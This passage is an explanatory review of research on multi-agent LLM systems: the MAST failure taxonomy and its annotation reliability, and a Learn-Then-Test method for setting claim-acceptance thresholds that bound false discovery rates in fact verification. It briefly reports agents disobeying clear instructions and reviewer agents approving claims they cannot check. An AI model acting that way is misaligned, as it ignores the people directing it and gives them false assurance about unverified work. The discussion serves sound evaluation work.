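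Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. This conclusion depends partly on how they named their groups of failures. They count an agent that disobeys a clear instruction under "specification issues", although a better model might have obeyed, so the 41.8% of failures in that group doesn't measure how often the design was at fault. Changing the design tests this more directly. New role descriptions and a different structure improved ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, by only 15.6%. They take this as a sign that ChatDev needs deeper changes, but it could equally mean that much of the problem lay in the models, which were from the GPT-4o generation.

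The reported agreement between annotators, a kappa of 0.88, comes from three people labelling 15 records. In their first round, on five records, kappa was only 0.24, and they then rewrote, merged and split the types together until they agreed. People who had developed the definitions could therefore apply them consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. An LLM judge that used the scheme agreed with the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.77.

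MAST and the step-finding benchmarks are useful for different repairs. An engineer fixing a wrong figure that entered at one step needs to know which step it was. If reviewers in many runs approve claims they cannot check, MAST's failure category is more informative than the name of the last reviewer.

### From a score to a threshold

Even with a well-tested detector, someone usually has to decide how high a claim's score must be before the claim goes into the report. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) choose this threshold to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those accepted, below a set limit.

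Their system first lowers its confidence in a claim when the agents disagree about the facts. For example, three agents might score one claim 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7. Both averages are 0.9, but the second claim ends up with a lower score. The system then sets the threshold with a general statistical method called Learn-Then-Test, which works roughly as follows:

1. People label a sample of claims as true or false, and the system scores them.
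2. For each possible threshold, a statistical test starts from the assumption that the threshold is unsafe, for instance that more than 2% of the claims it accepts are false.
3. The method keeps only thresholds for which the data reject this assumption, with a correction for having tested several. It then picks the one that accepts the most claims.

To certify at the usual 5% level that fewer than 2% of the claims a threshold accepts are false, a tester needs 149 labelled accepted claims, all of them true. If the false share were 2%, the chance of finding no false claims among 149 would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. If one accepted claim is false, the sample must contain 236 accepted claims. Someone who tests ten thresholds with the simplest correction for multiple tests needs 263 accepted claims, all of them true.

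With the same 2% limit, Kostka and Chudziak's system accepted 71.7% of the claims it should have accepted, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. Because the limit is the same, the benefit of penalizing disagreement is that fewer good claims go to a person for review.

This approach doesn't require the agents' errors to be independent, because the test measures only how often accepted claims are false, whatever the reason. If agents often agree on the same wrong claims, those claims get high scores, so fewer thresholds pass and the system accepts fewer claims. In the worst case, no threshold passes. The penalty doesn't lower the score of a unanimous error, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

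The bound depends on the labelled sample. The claims must be independent draws from the same kind of material the system will later check, so 149 claims from three reports carry less information than 149 from separate reports. Changing the subject or the model behind one agent can invalidate the threshold. The labelling error rate must also be lower than the bound. If experts wrongly label 3% of false claims as true, the effect is small, but if they mislabel 3% of all accepted claims, a 2% bound is of little use.

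Finally, the limit applies to accepted claims as a whole. Suppose 80% of them are calculations, all correct, and 20% are interpretations, of which one in ten is false. Then exactly 2% of all accepted claims are false, but 10% of the interpretations are. For the limit to hold for interpretations such as "the new page increases purchases", a company would have to set a separate threshold for them, using at least 149 labelled interpretations that the threshold accepts.
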